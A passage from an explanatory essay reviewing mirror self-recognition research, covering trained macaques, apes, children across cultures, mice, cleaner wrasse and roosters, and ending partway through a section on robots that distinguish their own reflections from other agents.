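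Gong said that monkeys have the "hardware" for self-recognition but need training to acquire the "software". The metaphor leaves open whether training created the ability, as new software would, or only gave the monkeys a way to show a sense of self that the hardware already provided. Gong told Scientific American that it is "difficult to resolve" whether monkeys are self-aware. Toda and Platt (2015) were less reserved. In *Animal Cognition*, a commentary published alongside the experiment, they wrote that the finding closes a gap in the evolutionary continuity of animal cognition.

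### Anderson and Gallup's objections

Anderson and Gallup think the training produced a simulation of self-recognition, much as coaching can raise someone's score on an intelligence test without making them more intelligent. They give several arguments for this in their 2015 review, some stronger than others.

The monkeys had earned food for touching their faces over thousands of trials, so one objection is that they would naturally reach for a mark they saw in the mirror, and then look at their fingers as they might after touching any sore place. This seems right about the tests in the chair, where the mark, the posture and the response were nearly the same as in training. It also makes the finger-sniffing less significant, which looked like curiosity in Gallup's chimpanzees but in these monkeys could be a habit left over from training with the laser. The four untrained monkeys don't help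 to answer the objection, because they had missed both the pairing of sight with touch and the weeks of being fed for touching their faces. A better comparison would have been a monkey that learned to touch an irritating spot for food with no mirror in the room.

Anderson and Gallup also point out that, after training, the monkeys touched laser spots on the cage wall as well as on visible parts of their own bodies. They infer that the monkeys were treating their bodies as just another part of the environment. But an animal can want to touch a spot on the wall and a spot on its arm without confusing the wall with the arm. Ahmad and colleagues' untrained baboons sometimes took an obvious interest in the laser spot while it was still on the ground. Touching spots on the wall does show that the trained monkeys were looking for spots, so their touching one on the face is little evidence of whether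 they cared that the face was theirs.

Anderson and Gallup also objected to the dye. They thought it looked very fresh in the videos and that the monkeys could probably see or feel it without the mirror. If so, touching the dye does not show that the monkeys recognized themselves. This objection does not apply to the tests with the harmless light, which leaves no residue, or to a mark that existed only on a video screen.

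The most important disagreement is over what the monkeys did in their cages. Chang and colleagues say that the trained monkeys spontaneously explored unseen parts of their bodies. Anderson and Gallup compared the videos with films of chimpanzees and saw no such exploration. They thought the monkeys' actions were simple and stereotyped, such as pulling at the hair on the face or head, unlike chimpanzees' careful and varied inspection of the inside of their mouths. Ahmad and colleagues agree with Chang and colleagues, although their own baboons did not explore themselves this way. They note that the trained monkeys used the mirror to groom under their chins and inspect their genitals, and argue that the training cannot explain these behaviours because nobody trained them. They think macaques have a capacity similar in kind to a chimpanzee's, though not equal in degree.

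Both descriptions could be accurate, since a monkey may explore itself with a mirror but do so less richly than an ape. Settling this would require observers to score unlabelled clips of trained monkeys, untrained monkeys and chimpanzees. Rajala and colleagues' observers knew the hypothesis when they scored their videos, and Anderson and Gallup knew which animals they were watching.

Anderson and Gallup seem less strict with apes. The same review describes Mopie, a gorilla that had failed earlier tests. Two researchers trained him to peel coloured stickers off the walls of his enclosure and off his own body in exchange for food. He later looked in a mirror, found a sticker on his head, removed it and traded it in. He also touched a laser spot below his chin that he could see only in the mirror, but did not respond to one on his head. Mopie was familiar with stickers and had earned food for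 removing them from both walls and his body. Anderson and Gallup hold these same features against the monkeys, but don't raise either one about him. They call the gorilla evidence as a whole mixed, and conclude from it that some gorillas may have the underlying capacity. Most great apes pass without training, so it is not unreasonable to read an ape's trained pass more generously. But then the verdict depends more on what one already believes about the species than on the trained pass itself.

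They also proposed taking the mirrors away from the trained monkeys for a while to see whether they would treat their reflections as strangers when the mirrors returned. Macaques that have got used to a mirror do this after only a few days without it. Chimpanzees' reactions are much more stable. When researchers retested 12 chimpanzees after eight years, 67% reacted as they had the first time. If a trained monkey threatened its reflection when the mirror returned, the case for self-recognition would be a good deal weaker.

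### Moving the training off the body

The Institute of Neuroscience's *Monkeys Spontaneously Show Mirror Self-Recognition after Learning Precise Instrumental Mirror Use* (2017) acknowledges that critics had asked whether the laboratory's first result was a simple conditioned response, because the monkeys had been trained on their own faces. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore kept the training away from the face.

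The report is Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys after learning precise visual-proprioceptive association*. The monkeys again sat in a chair with their heads fixed in front of a mirror. The experimenters shone a weak laser pointer at a nearby board, placed so that the monkey could see the spot only in the mirror. To earn food, the monkey had to touch the exact place at the right time. This teaches what the title calls a visual-proprioceptive association, a learned link between where something appears in a mirror and where the body must move to reach it. (Proprioception is the sense of where one's own limbs are.)

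Liu and colleagues report that training took two to four weeks. By the end, the monkeys succeeded up to 100% of the time, and they continued to do so without food rewards. The experimenters then moved the spot from the board to the monkey's face. All three trained monkeys touched it, and all three also passed the mark test with dye, first in the chair and then in the home cage, where they were free to move. In the cage they also used the mirror to explore parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see, which untrained monkeys did not do.

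Two further controls tested whether the monkeys had learned a crude rule, such as "when you see a monkey's face with a spot on it, touch your own". Discover's *Monkeys Learn to Recognize Themselves in a Mirror* describes one in which the experimenters caged a trained monkey with an untrained one that had a mark on its face. The trained monkey rubbed and licked its companion's mark and left its own face alone. Liu and colleagues describe the other, in which a trained and an untrained monkey shared a cage divided by a partition. The two interacted socially when the partition was glass, but when it was a mirror, only the trained monkey responded to its own image by touching itself.

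This partly answers the 2015 objections. Nobody had irritated these monkeys' faces or fed them for touching their faces, so the first touch to the face was real transfer, and more of it than Epstein's pigeons needed. Macaques touch visible marks without training, so these monkeys needed only the other half of Epstein's programme, in a more exacting form, and then combined the two. The result also suggests why ordinary macaques fail even though they can use mirrors. Reaching for a spot on your own brow requires a much more accurate idea of its location than turning to look at a person behind you does.

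The point about walls and bodies still holds, however, and the new method strengthens it. These monkeys had spent weeks learning to use the mirror to find a spot and put a finger on it. The same skill would let a monkey touch a spot on its face without knowing that the face was its own. The control with a marked companion doesn't exclude this explanation, because a monkey that reaches for spots where they really are would reach for the companion's face too. Excluding it would take a test in which a monkey that only locates spots would behave differently from one that recognises itself. For example, experimenters might show a trained monkey two marks at once in the mirror, one on its own face and one on a block of wood beside it, with no food for touching either, and see whether it treats them differently.

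The monkeys' behavior when there was no spot to find is therefore the best evidence, but it is also the evidence with the least count data available.

### Better at mirrors, or aware of themselves

The 2017 experiment persuaded some people who had doubted the first. Annika Paukner, a scientist at the US National Institutes of Health who was not involved, had never seen anything like the monkeys' unprompted use of the mirror. In Popular Science's *The test used to see if animals are self-aware might not actually work*, she called the paper the most convincing she had read so far and said she would expect such behaviour from a great ape.

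Paukner explained that most experimenters train monkeys until they perform perfectly and then stop. The Shanghai laboratory continued for about two more weeks. Paukner suspected that this overtraining taught the monkeys how mirrors work in general, not only how to locate a spot in this one. She was not sure that they had gained a different sense of themselves.

This fits what happened in the home cage. A monkey that had learned how reflected space corresponds to real space could still use the mirror when it was free to move about, whereas one that had only memorised where to reach for each position in the mirror, with its head clamped, could not. It would also have a new way to groom, which monkeys do all day, and Epstein and Koerner's account of how a chimpanzee comes to clean its teeth in a mirror would apply with little change. On Paukner's reading, then, training gives the monkey a new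 skill with mirrors but doesn't create whatever sense of its own body it has, which it had before training.

Rajala, quoted in the same article, also thinks the monkeys generalised what they had learned, but she sees this as the way self-recognition develops in anybody. Laboratory monkeys do whatever brings a reward, and "eventually you make these connections", as she thinks infants do. The 2017 paper takes a similar line to Rajala's own study, concluding that "bodily self-consciousness" may exist in many more species than supposed and that precise training is critical for *revealing* the ability. The experiment doesn't establish that training revealed an existing ability, because it shows only that the monkeys could do something after training that they couldn't do before. Evidence that they already had the ability would have to include some sign of it before training, and the untrained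 monkeys gave none.

Liu and colleagues accept that the trained monkeys recognise themselves. They still want to know when during training a monkey goes from using the mirror as a tool to inspecting itself, how young or old a monkey can be and still learn, and whether a trained monkey could pass the skill on to others in its group. Answering the first question would be especially useful, because self-inspection that appears gradually as reaching becomes more accurate would favour Paukner's explanation. If self-inspection instead appears suddenly and in many forms at once, after a period when the monkey could already reach accurately, another explanation is probably right.

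*Can self-awareness be taught?* (Huttunen, Adams and Platt, 2017), a commentary in the journal that published the second experiment, is subtitled "Monkeys pass the mirror test--again". Michael Platt also co-wrote the favourable commentary of 2015, so the two commentaries are not independent endorsements. The same laboratory ran both experiments, the second with three trained monkeys, so the experiments are not independent either. Anderson and Gallup had already insisted in 2015 that other scientists would have to repeat the result before anyone relied on it, and the tamarin case is a good reason for that caution.

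### A macaque that nobody rewarded for touching itself

The closest thing to an independent replication seems to be a study from Japan by Bretas, Taoka and colleagues (2021), *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque*. They worked with one female Japanese macaque, and mainly wanted a monkey that recognised itself so that they could record from its brain.

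For two weeks the monkey sat in front of a full-length mirror while an experimenter gently touched her and moved her arms and legs. As in the Shanghai laboratory's first experiment, she could see in the mirror what she was feeling, but there was no irritating laser and no task. Bretas and colleagues gave her a little food to keep her calm, but never as a reward for touching herself, in training or in testing. When they then shone a laser pointer on parts of her body that she could see only in the mirror, she repeatedly touched the right place. By the end of the two weeks she was also grooming parts of herself that she could see only in the mirror.

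If this result is typical, the objection about rewarded touching is much weaker, because the monkey had no rewarded touches to generalise from. But the result comes from one monkey, and Bretas and colleagues treat her behaviour as a preliminary. They give no count of her touches, no comparison with an untrained monkey, and no laser test from before the two weeks began. One monkey can show that the behaviour is possible if the observation is sound, but readers have little means of checking it.

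Their brain measurements are more detailed. They recorded from 822 neurons in and around the secondary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and the sense of the body. Of the 124 neurons that responded to something visual, 36 responded to events in the mirror. Thirty of these had receptive fields (the regions where a stimulus makes a neuron fire) in places the monkey could not see directly. One fired when the experimenter's hand approached her abdomen, and still fired when an opaque plate hid her abdomen so that she could see the hand only in the mirror. The other six responded to events at the mirror image. One of them fired in much the same way whether a hand approached the reflection of her face or her actual face.

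A smaller group of neurons responded differently when the monkey touched herself than when she touched other things. Seven responded when her hand touched a particular part of her body. One of these fired when her hand touched her mouth, but not when the experimenter held an object between her hand and mouth. Five others responded when she touched the experimenter or an object, but not when she touched herself.

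Bretas and colleagues call this evidence of mirror self-recognition at the level of single neurons. They acknowledge that the responses do not establish *conscious* self-recognition, which still has to be tested through behaviour, such as the mark test. Even their first claim may be too strong. A neuron that responds in the same way to a hand near the abdomen and to the reflection of that hand is matching mirrored space to the body, which is the same visual-proprioceptive association as before. This association helps explain how a trained monkey finds a spot on itself, but we would equally expect it in Paukner's monkey, which has learned more about mirrors without any change in its sense of self. The neurons for self-touch are not evidence about mirrors, since any monkey needs to tell its own mouth from a piece of fruit.

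An older experiment, which Anderson and Gallup discuss in their 2011 review, had a similar result. Researchers trained Japanese macaques to retrieve food with a tool, then hid each monkey's hand and let it watch the hand on a video monitor. Neurons in the parietal cortex that responded to an object approaching the hand came to respond when an object approached the hand's image on the screen. Anderson and Gallup thought it unclear how this trained response relates to self-recognition that develops naturally. The same doubt applies to the mirror-related neurons reported in 2021, which are different from the "mirror neurons" that respond to other animals' actions.

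The methods Bretas and colleagues used also have limits. The experimenter moved the monkey's arm, because she would not have made the same movement often enough by herself and the team wanted to avoid training her to do it. The experimenters judged most responses by eye and ear as they happened, with a second person checking, and recorded only 12 of the responsive neurons with synchronised video. All 36 neurons came from one monkey, so if she was unusual, they may all be unusual too.

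Most importantly, they made no recordings before she had spent her two weeks at the mirror. They acknowledge that they have yet to test whether her neurons would have responded to the reflection before then. Such early responses would have been the first sign that training uncovers something already present in a monkey's brain, while their absence would have suggested that the two weeks created the responses. *Multisensory integration and belief in the self*, a later discussion that draws on this experiment, assumes that macaques have no innate self-recognition and acquire it through training and habituation, but the experiment can't show that because its recordings began after the habituation.

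## How rearing, experience and culture affect who passes

A chimpanzee that passes the mark test without training has still had years of experience. If chimpanzees and children learn in those years roughly what experimenters taught pigeons and monkeys, a trained pass and a spontaneous one may differ mainly in whether experimenters arranged the learning.

Even people have to learn some of what passing requires. Epstein and Koerner retell the case of a man born blind who gained his sight. He had to keep reminding himself that a mirror was fixed to a wall, because he "saw" objects in a space behind it. He was presumably as self-aware as anyone and only lacked practice with mirrors. It is harder to tell whether experience also helps build the capacity the mark test is supposed to reveal.

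### Chimpanzees raised alone

In 1971 Gallup and three colleagues compared wild-born chimpanzees living in group cages with laboratory-born chimpanzees that had grown up alone. Each animal spent nine days with a mirror. The wild-born ones looked at it often at first and then lost interest, but the isolated ones kept looking. In the mark test, the wild-born chimpanzees touched their marks 13.5 times as often as the isolated ones.

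The two groups differed in where they were born as well as in how much company they had. Hill, Bundy, Gallup and McClure came closer to isolating the effect of company in a 1970 study. They tested three more chimpanzees that had grown up alone, and none showed signs of recognising itself. They then housed two of them together for three months. When retested, both showed signs of self-recognition, while the one that had stayed alone did not.

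Gallup took these results as support for the idea, from the sociologists Charles Cooley and George Herbert Mead, that a sense of self develops through dealings with others. Mead thought that one must see oneself from another's point of view to form a sense of self. On this account, a chimpanzee that has never lived with another chimpanzee lacks the self-concept it needs to recognise itself in the mirror.

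Epstein and Koerner think Gallup dismissed simpler explanations too quickly. One is that isolation might impair learning in general. Gallup rejected this because isolated animals become very emotional in new situations, which can make them seem worse at learning than they are. Epstein and Koerner reply that the emotion is a good explanation, since an anxious animal that keeps reacting to its reflection will have trouble learning how the mirror works. They add that an isolated chimpanzee has never seen how other chimpanzees normally behave, so it may not notice anything odd about one that copies its every movement. Gallup thought the animals' lasting interest in the mirror counted against this, but Epstein and Koerner don't see why it should.

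Another experiment they describe may explain that lasting interest. Gallup and McClure found that rhesus monkeys raised in isolation preferred looking at their own reflection to looking at another isolated monkey, while wild-born monkeys preferred a real companion. A reflection never starts an encounter, which may suit an animal with no social experience. If the isolated chimpanzees used the mirror as undemanding company, they could have watched it for nine days without learning whose image it was.

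Three months with a companion could have calmed the two chimpanzees in the 1970 study, shown them how another chimpanzee behaves, or given them a sense of self, and any of these could have produced the same result. The study also left only one animal alone for comparison. It would help to test whether an isolated chimpanzee can use a mirror to find food. If it did so readily but never recognised itself, neither anxiety nor a general learning deficit would explain its failure very well, which would strengthen Gallup's account.

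Whichever explanation is right, these experiments suggest that a chimpanzee needs company to recognise itself. Company alone does not seem to be enough, since macaques also live in groups and fail even after years with a mirror.

Sharing a mirror with a familiar companion doesn't help rhesus monkeys recognise themselves either. Gallup, Wallnau and Suarez gave a rhesus mother and her six-month-old infant more than 1,000 hours with the same mirror. They reasoned that each monkey would recognise the other's reflection and could then work out that the remaining reflection was its own. When the experimenters marked both animals' eyebrows, the infant repeatedly groomed the mark on its mother's face, but neither monkey touched the mark on its own. Two infants that lived together in front of a mirror for 14 weeks behaved the same way.

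An experience can therefore be necessary for a capacity without being enough to produce it. A child must hear speech to learn a language, but a cat that hears the same speech does not learn one. Similarly, the trained monkeys in Shanghai may have needed their training to pass, but this doesn't show that the training gave them everything they used.

### Age and time at the mirror

If chimpanzees gradually learn to recognise themselves, older ones should do better, and they do up to a certain age. Anderson and Gallup describe a 1993 study by Povinelli and colleagues of 92 captive chimpanzees, the largest comparison of ages at the time of their review. Only one of the 46 animals between 2 and 6 years old recognised itself. Signs of self-recognition were most common between the ages of 8 and 15, and older adults showed fewer signs and took less interest in their reflections.

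Other researchers have found self-recognition much earlier. In one study, chimpanzees showed convincing signs of it at about two and a half years. Bard and colleagues put the age at 24 months when they counted any mirror-guided touch to the body, and at 28 months when they counted touches to the mark. Differences in upbringing or testing probably contributed to the gap between 28 months and 8 years, which seems too wide for scoring alone to explain.

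The pass rate for chimpanzees is also easy to misstate. Parishar, Mohapatra and Iyengar (2021), in *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, report that nine of 92 chimpanzees passed. But the touch counts that Heyes cited from Povinelli's study cover only 30 animals. If the nine came from those 30, the pass rate among chimpanzees that took the test was 30% rather than about 10%.

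Comparing chimpanzees of different ages can't separate learning from maturation, because older chimpanzees have both more developed brains and more experience. How quickly some animals pass is more informative. One chimpanzee that Suarez and Gallup tested recognised itself after four days with a mirror. In another study, several zoo bonobos used a mirror to pick at their noses and the skin around their eyes the first time they saw one. These animals may have learned something from reflections in windows or water beforehand, but they did not need weeks of practice at a mirror. Two young chimpanzees still recognised themselves after a year without a mirror.

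### Gorillas, with and without special upbringing

Gorillas are closely related to chimpanzees, yet most of those tested did not recognise themselves. Suarez and Gallup's gorillas were very interested in a mark on the wrist but ignored the one on the brow. Ledbetter and Basen gave two zoo gorillas almost 400 hours each with a mirror, and neither passed.

The best-known exception is Koko, a gorilla who learned signs from American Sign Language. She reportedly groomed her face, picked at her teeth and adorned herself in front of mirrors from the age of three and a half. At 19 she took a mark test that included sham sessions, in which the experimenters went through the motions of marking her without leaving a mark. She almost never touched the target area of her head in those sessions, but touched it nearly 50 times when it was marked and she could see herself.

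Povinelli suggested in 1994 that sign-language training and a life among people might bring out a dormant capacity for self-recognition in gorillas. Koko fits this suggestion, but she is one gorilla and may have been unusual to begin with. Gorillas raised differently can also pass. Xebo, a 17-year-old zoo gorilla, touched his mark significantly more often with a mirror than without one. Otto, a 45-year-old, also touched his mark most when he could see the mirror, though he never used it to explore the rest of his body. Neither treated the reflection as another gorilla when first shown the mirror, so temperament may matter as well as training and upbringing.

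Training gave a more puzzling result with Mopie, the sticker-trading gorilla, who touched a laser spot below his chin but not one on his head. He had already earned rewards for touching laser spots, so he had a reason to reach for both. If he had understood that he was looking at himself, the spot on his head should have been no harder to touch than the one below his chin, unless he didn't notice it.

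Gallup suggests instead that gorillas are losing the capacity through evolution because changes in how they compete for mates have made it less useful. Both his explanation and Povinelli's allow some gorillas to keep an ability that most never show, so training or an unusual upbringing could reveal the ability without creating it. But too few gorillas have passed, and they differ in too many ways, to show that this happened.

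### Children in different cultures

Children in different places start to pass the mark test at very different ages. *Cultural differences in self-awareness* reports that Costa Rican infants were more likely to recognise themselves by 18 to 20 months than Nso infants in Cameroon. It also describes a 2012 study by Kärtner, Keller and colleagues of children aged 16 to 21 months, in which more children passed in urban Germany and urban India than in rural India and rural Cameroon. The results from India show that pass rates can differ within a country as well as between countries.

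Broesch and colleagues reported the most extreme result in 2010, after testing children aged 18 months to 6 years in several countries. In Kenya, only two of 82 children passed or paid any attention to the mark. It is very hard to believe that the rest lacked a self-concept. A five-year-old can say her own name and tell you what she did yesterday, so if she doesn't touch a mark on her face, the test has probably missed her self-concept. Broesch and colleagues suggested that the failures reflect different cultural attitudes to autonomy, and did not conclude that the children failed to recognise themselves.

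Kärtner's study offers some support for this idea. The differences between its four groups were largely related to how much the children's caretakers emphasised individuality and autonomy. A child whose family encourages independence might develop a sense of herself earlier, or she might only feel freer to wipe off something that an adult has put on her face. Culture could therefore affect the capacity itself or only whether the child shows it.

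Research in Vanuatu, an island nation in the South Pacific, gives some reason to think that development differs too. Cebioğlu and Broesch (2021), in *Explaining cross-cultural variation in mirror self-recognition*, found that 7% of the ni-Vanuatu toddlers they tested passed, compared with 68% of Canadian toddlers. Toddlers whose mothers imitated them more were also more likely to pass. A mother who copies her child moves when and how the child moves, a little like a mirror image, and this might help the child to see herself from outside, much as Mead imagined. But this is a correlation, and mothers may imitate a child more when the child already responds to being copied.

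The low pass rate among ni-Vanuatu toddlers seems to reflect a delay more than a lasting inability. Petrović, Schäfer and colleagues tested 56 children aged 17 to 36 months in a rural farming community, and 29% passed (*Mirror Self-Recognition in ni-Vanuatu Toddlers*, accepted January 2026). The youngest child to pass was 24 months old, so a study that stopped at that age would have missed nearly all the passes. The pass rate rose with age, and most children passed by the end of their third year.

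Petrović and colleagues also gave the children a control test with a mark on the leg, and watched for embarrassment and grooming in front of the mirror. Children who did better with the leg mark tended to do better with the face mark, so the result seems to depend on something besides recognising a face, perhaps a willingness to deal with marks. Those who passed were also more likely to groom themselves or look embarrassed, which is harder to explain by an interest in marks. This is some evidence that a pass is a sign of self-awareness in these children, even though the Kenyan results make a failure nearly uninformative.

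### Infants who practised touching their faces

Cross-cultural studies compare children who differ in many ways at once. In an experiment, researchers can change one kind of experience and see whether the children pass earlier. A team led by Lisa Chinn and Jeffrey Lockman did this with touch.

To wipe a mark off your nose, you have to know where your nose is and how to get your hand there, and infants are not born with this skill. In *Reaching to the Self*, Leed, Chinn and Lockman (2019) tested whether 78 infants aged 7 to 21 months could reach small vibrating targets placed on their heads and arms. Older infants did better, and infants who located a target by eye were more likely to reach it. An infant who fails the mark test might recognise her reflection but be poor at finding a place on her own face.

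In the later experiment, which Robards-Forbes describes in *Touch and See*, researchers put vibrating discs on infants' faces, beginning at about 14 months. The infants could feel a disc and reach for it. They also spent time looking in a mirror before taking the mark test. A control group had mirrors but no discs. The infants who had practised with the discs recognised themselves at a younger age. Time in front of a mirror does not explain the difference, since both groups had mirrors. *Self-recognition* (2024), a commentary in *Current Biology*, attributes the effect to touching a felt target while looking in the mirror.

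This procedure closely resembles the first experiment in Shanghai, in which monkeys felt a laser on their faces and saw it in a mirror. Unlike the monkeys, nearly all the infants would eventually have passed without help. Anderson and Gallup objected that the monkeys had learned to touch their faces in front of a mirror. The same objection could apply to the infants, but few people would say that a child who passes after this kind of practice only simulates self-recognition. This suggests that practice alone does not make a trained pass suspect, and that critics of the monkey experiments need other evidence, such as how the animals behave when there is no mark.

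The practice could have improved the infants' map of their own faces, taught them how places on the face correspond to places in the mirror, or just made them quicker to reach for anything on their skin. Testing infants who practised with the discs away from any mirror would help to separate these possibilities. If they passed just as early, knowledge of the body would be the important part.

UT Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch* presents the result as a challenge to the assumption that early self-recognition is hardwired. The experiment is evidence against the view that self-recognition simply appears at a certain age, whatever the child has been doing. But practice can make a skill appear earlier without being its source. A child may be born with a strong disposition to learn to recognise herself that still depends on ordinary experience, including touching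 her own face, as every infant does.

### What mice needed

Researchers have more control over a mouse's experience than over a child's. Yokose, Marks and Kitamura (2024) put ink on the heads of mice and found that, under certain conditions, the mice groomed their heads more in front of a mirror (*Visuotactile integration facilitates mirror-induced self-directed behavior through activation of hippocampal neuronal ensembles*). The mice had black fur and the ink was white (Benke, *Mirror Insight*). The mice did this only when they could see a mirror, according to the team's grant summary, *Neural circuit mechanisms for a mirror-induced self-directed behavior*.

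Three conditions had to hold:

- The mice had to be thoroughly used to mirrors.
- They had to have lived with other mice, and specifically with mice that looked like them.
- They had to be able to feel the ink.

The third condition breaks the mark test's rule that the animal must learn about the mark only from the mirror. Yokose acknowledges this, and ZME Science quotes him saying "we have to put a lot of ink on their heads". He says chimpanzees and humans don't need this extra cue. Still, if the feel of the ink had been enough, the mice would have groomed just as much without a mirror. They seem to have combined what they saw with what they felt, as the infants with the vibrating discs did during practice. The team plans to test whether mice notice a change in their reflection when they can't feel it.

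An earlier experiment with less mirror experience and a lighter mark produced no such behaviour. Ueno, Suemitsu and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioural Changes in Mice after Getting Accustomed to the Mirror*, stuck red tape, 2 by 5 millimetres, on the heads of ten mice. These mice spent more time near a mirror than near a plain board, while mice without tape did the opposite, so the taped mice apparently noticed something. But no mouse tried to remove the tape, even in a further test where the mice had spent a night with a mirror in their cage. This is consistent with Yokose and colleagues' claim that both touch and long familiarity matter, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

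To find the memory the mice were using, Yokose and colleagues suppressed neurons in part of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, and the mice groomed the ink less. Some neurons that were active when a mouse first saw the mirror became active again when it returned, and the behaviour depended on them. The researchers suggest that these cells store a visual image of the self, which the mouse builds from social experience and time with mirrors.

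The same neurons also responded when the mouse saw another mouse of its own strain. The stored image may be of the kind of mouse it grew up with, not of itself in particular. That would explain why the mice needed similar-looking companions. It would also make "self-image" too strong a name for what the neurons store, because the mouse could groom only because it noticed something wrong with the mouse in the mirror and felt something on its own head. The isolated chimpanzees may have lacked similar knowledge, since Epstein and Koerner suggested that they had never learned what another chimpanzee is like.

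### Cleaner wrasse and marks that resemble parasites

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that lives by picking parasites off larger fish. Masanori Kohda and colleagues chose it partly because it is good at spotting marks on skin and has a reason to respond to them, as they explain in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (2019). Since a fish has no hands to touch a mark with, they marked its throat and counted how often it scraped its throat against the bottom of the tank.

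Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues have since repeated the result with more fish. In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022), they gave 14 new fish a brown mark, and all 14 scraped their throats, but only when there was a mirror. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (2023), all ten fish passed, scraping an average of 2.85 times an hour. None scraped its throat before it was marked, or after it was marked but before it could see the mirror. Some small groups of chimpanzees have done equally well, including Gallup's original four, but Povinelli's much larger sample did not.

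Wrasse with blue or green marks did not scrape, so the fish seem to pass only when the mark looks like something they would want to remove. An automatic reaction to parasites, without self-recognition, might also explain this. Kohda's team addressed that possibility in 2019, pointing out that wrasse normally bite parasites, so an automatic reaction should have made them bite the mirror. This partly answers the objection, because the fish had to direct a different action at their own bodies. The colour of the mark seems to have affected their motivation to do so.

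Experience also mattered, as fish that had never seen a mirror scraped less than those that were used to one. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces*, a 2024 review, describes tests with photographs that show more clearly what changed. Before the wrasse had seen a mirror, they attacked a photograph of themselves as they would attack a stranger. After they had lived with a mirror and passed the mark test, they attacked their own photograph much less than a stranger's. The researchers tested the fish both before and after, which Bretas and colleagues did not do with their macaque, so they can attribute the change to something that happened in between.

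The fish may simply have got used to the face they saw in the mirror, as they might to a harmless neighbour's. That would explain the photographs, but not why the fish scraped their own throats when the face in the mirror had a mark on it. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019), the primatologist Frans de Waal was more cautious about the first study. He noted that the fish swam upside down and repeated odd movements in front of the mirror up to 400 times a day, and he thought it speculative to say that they were testing how the reflection followed them. He also found it generous to count the scraping as self-inspection, because the fish does not touch itself with a limb. His doubts apply less to the later controls than to the comparison with chimpanzees, which explore themselves in the mirror in many ways unrelated to parasites.

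If an animal responds only to marks that matter to it, a different kind of test might suit some species better. A rooster tends to give an alarm call when it sees a hawk if it has company, but not if it is alone. Hillemacher, Ocklenburg and colleagues (2023) used this behaviour in *Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror*. When they projected a hawk's silhouette overhead, the roosters mostly called if they could see another rooster, and mostly kept quiet if they were alone or facing a mirror. Eighteen of them also took the standard mark test, with coloured powder, and failed. Hillemacher and colleagues think the roosters may have recognised their reflections. But a rooster could also keep quiet because it notices that the reflection doesn't behave enough like a rooster to be worth warning, without recognising the reflection as its own.

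## Robots and vision-language agents in front of a mirror

A robot's pass on a mirror test is easier to explain than an animal's, because the engineers who built the robot know what each component does and can say which parts of the performance it learned and which they supplied. Nobody can say for certain why a rooster keeps quiet in front of a mirror, or what a chimpanzee works out before it touches its brow.

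### Nico and the moving arm

Nico is a humanoid robot at Yale with roughly the proportions of a one-year-old child. In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) used it to examine the psychologist Robert Mitchell's theory of how animals and children recognise themselves. Mitchell proposed that an animal only needs to match the movements it feels itself making with the movements it sees, whereas Gallup thinks it needs some idea of how it appears to others. Nico has no social understanding, so if it could pick out its reflection by matching movement, Mitchell's proposal would at least be workable.

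Nico's program tracks each moving object in the camera image and compares three explanations for its movement:

- The object is inanimate, and only seems to move now and then because of noise in the image.
- The object is part of Nico, so it should move when Nico's motors run and stay still when they stop.
- The object is another agent, which starts and stops for reasons the program cannot observe and has to estimate.

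After each frame, the program calculates the probability of the latest observation under each explanation and multiplies that explanation's running product by that probability.

An invented example with simpler numbers shows how quickly the evidence builds up. Suppose a robot's own reflection matches its commands in 90% of frames, with camera errors spoiling the rest, and somebody else's arm matches in 50% by chance. The robot watches an arm for ten frames, and nine match. The probability of that particular run of frames is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, if the arm is the robot's own, and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, if it is somebody else's. The first probability is about 40 times the second, so the evidence favours "self" by about 40 to 1. Each match multiplies the odds by 1.8, and each mismatch divides them by 5. If only five of the ten frames had matched, the odds would be about 165 to 1 against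 "self".

The real program uses a better model of another agent than a coin toss, because it accounts for people's tendency to keep moving once they start. If a person happens to wave while Nico waves, the frames in which both keep moving provide very little evidence about whether Nico is seeing itself or someone else. Most of the evidence comes from moments when one of them starts or stops and the other does not.

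Gold and Scassellati had Nico watch its own arm for four minutes, without a mirror, as the arm swept to a new position every five seconds or so. They deliberately set every probability the program had to learn from these observations to a useless starting value of 0.5. By the end, the program had learned that the arm appeared to move in about 73% of frames when the motors were running and 11% when they were not, and that inanimate objects appeared to move in 2%. They then froze these values and put Nico in front of a mirror. After one complete movement of the arm, the program classified the reflection as "self", and this classification did not change afterwards. Gold also sat in front of Nico for two minutes, during which he checked his watch, drank water and juggled, and the program classified him as another agent. The researchers ran the whole experiment 20 times.

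In Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*, Scassellati calls the method "this dumb simple algorithm". He and Gold supplied the three explanations, the label "self", and the software that finds moving objects. Nico learned little more than a few probabilities. It did not take the mark test, and its vision software could pick out its arm but not the rest of its body. Gold and Scassellati's *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency* describes another version of the method, which recognises the robot's own movements by the usual delay between a command and its visible effect.

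The label "self" overstates the result. The program puts Nico's real arm and the reflected arm in the same category, and nothing in it represents one as an image of the other. The results would have been the same if the designers had called the category "things that move when the motors run". Pigeons also seem to detect when movement they see matches their own, yet they do not pass the mark test without training, so matching movement is probably only part of what the test requires.

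### Robots that predict their reflection

Nico's program registers only whether something moves. In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) had a robot called TIAGo learn to predict where its hand would appear in the camera image. The robot waved its hand left and right in front of a mirror, with random pauses so that the movement had no regular rhythm. The program's predictions were badly wrong at first but good after about ten seconds of learning. As they continued to come true, the program accumulated evidence that the robot was producing the movement it saw.

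The team put TIAGo in ten random positions in front of the mirror and ran ten trials in each, and the program classified the reflection as TIAGo every time. They also had TIAGo face a similar robot that made the same waving movements at different times. The program found no relation between TIAGo's commands and the camera images, so it classified the other robot as not TIAGo. It did the same with a person who tried to copy TIAGo's movements.

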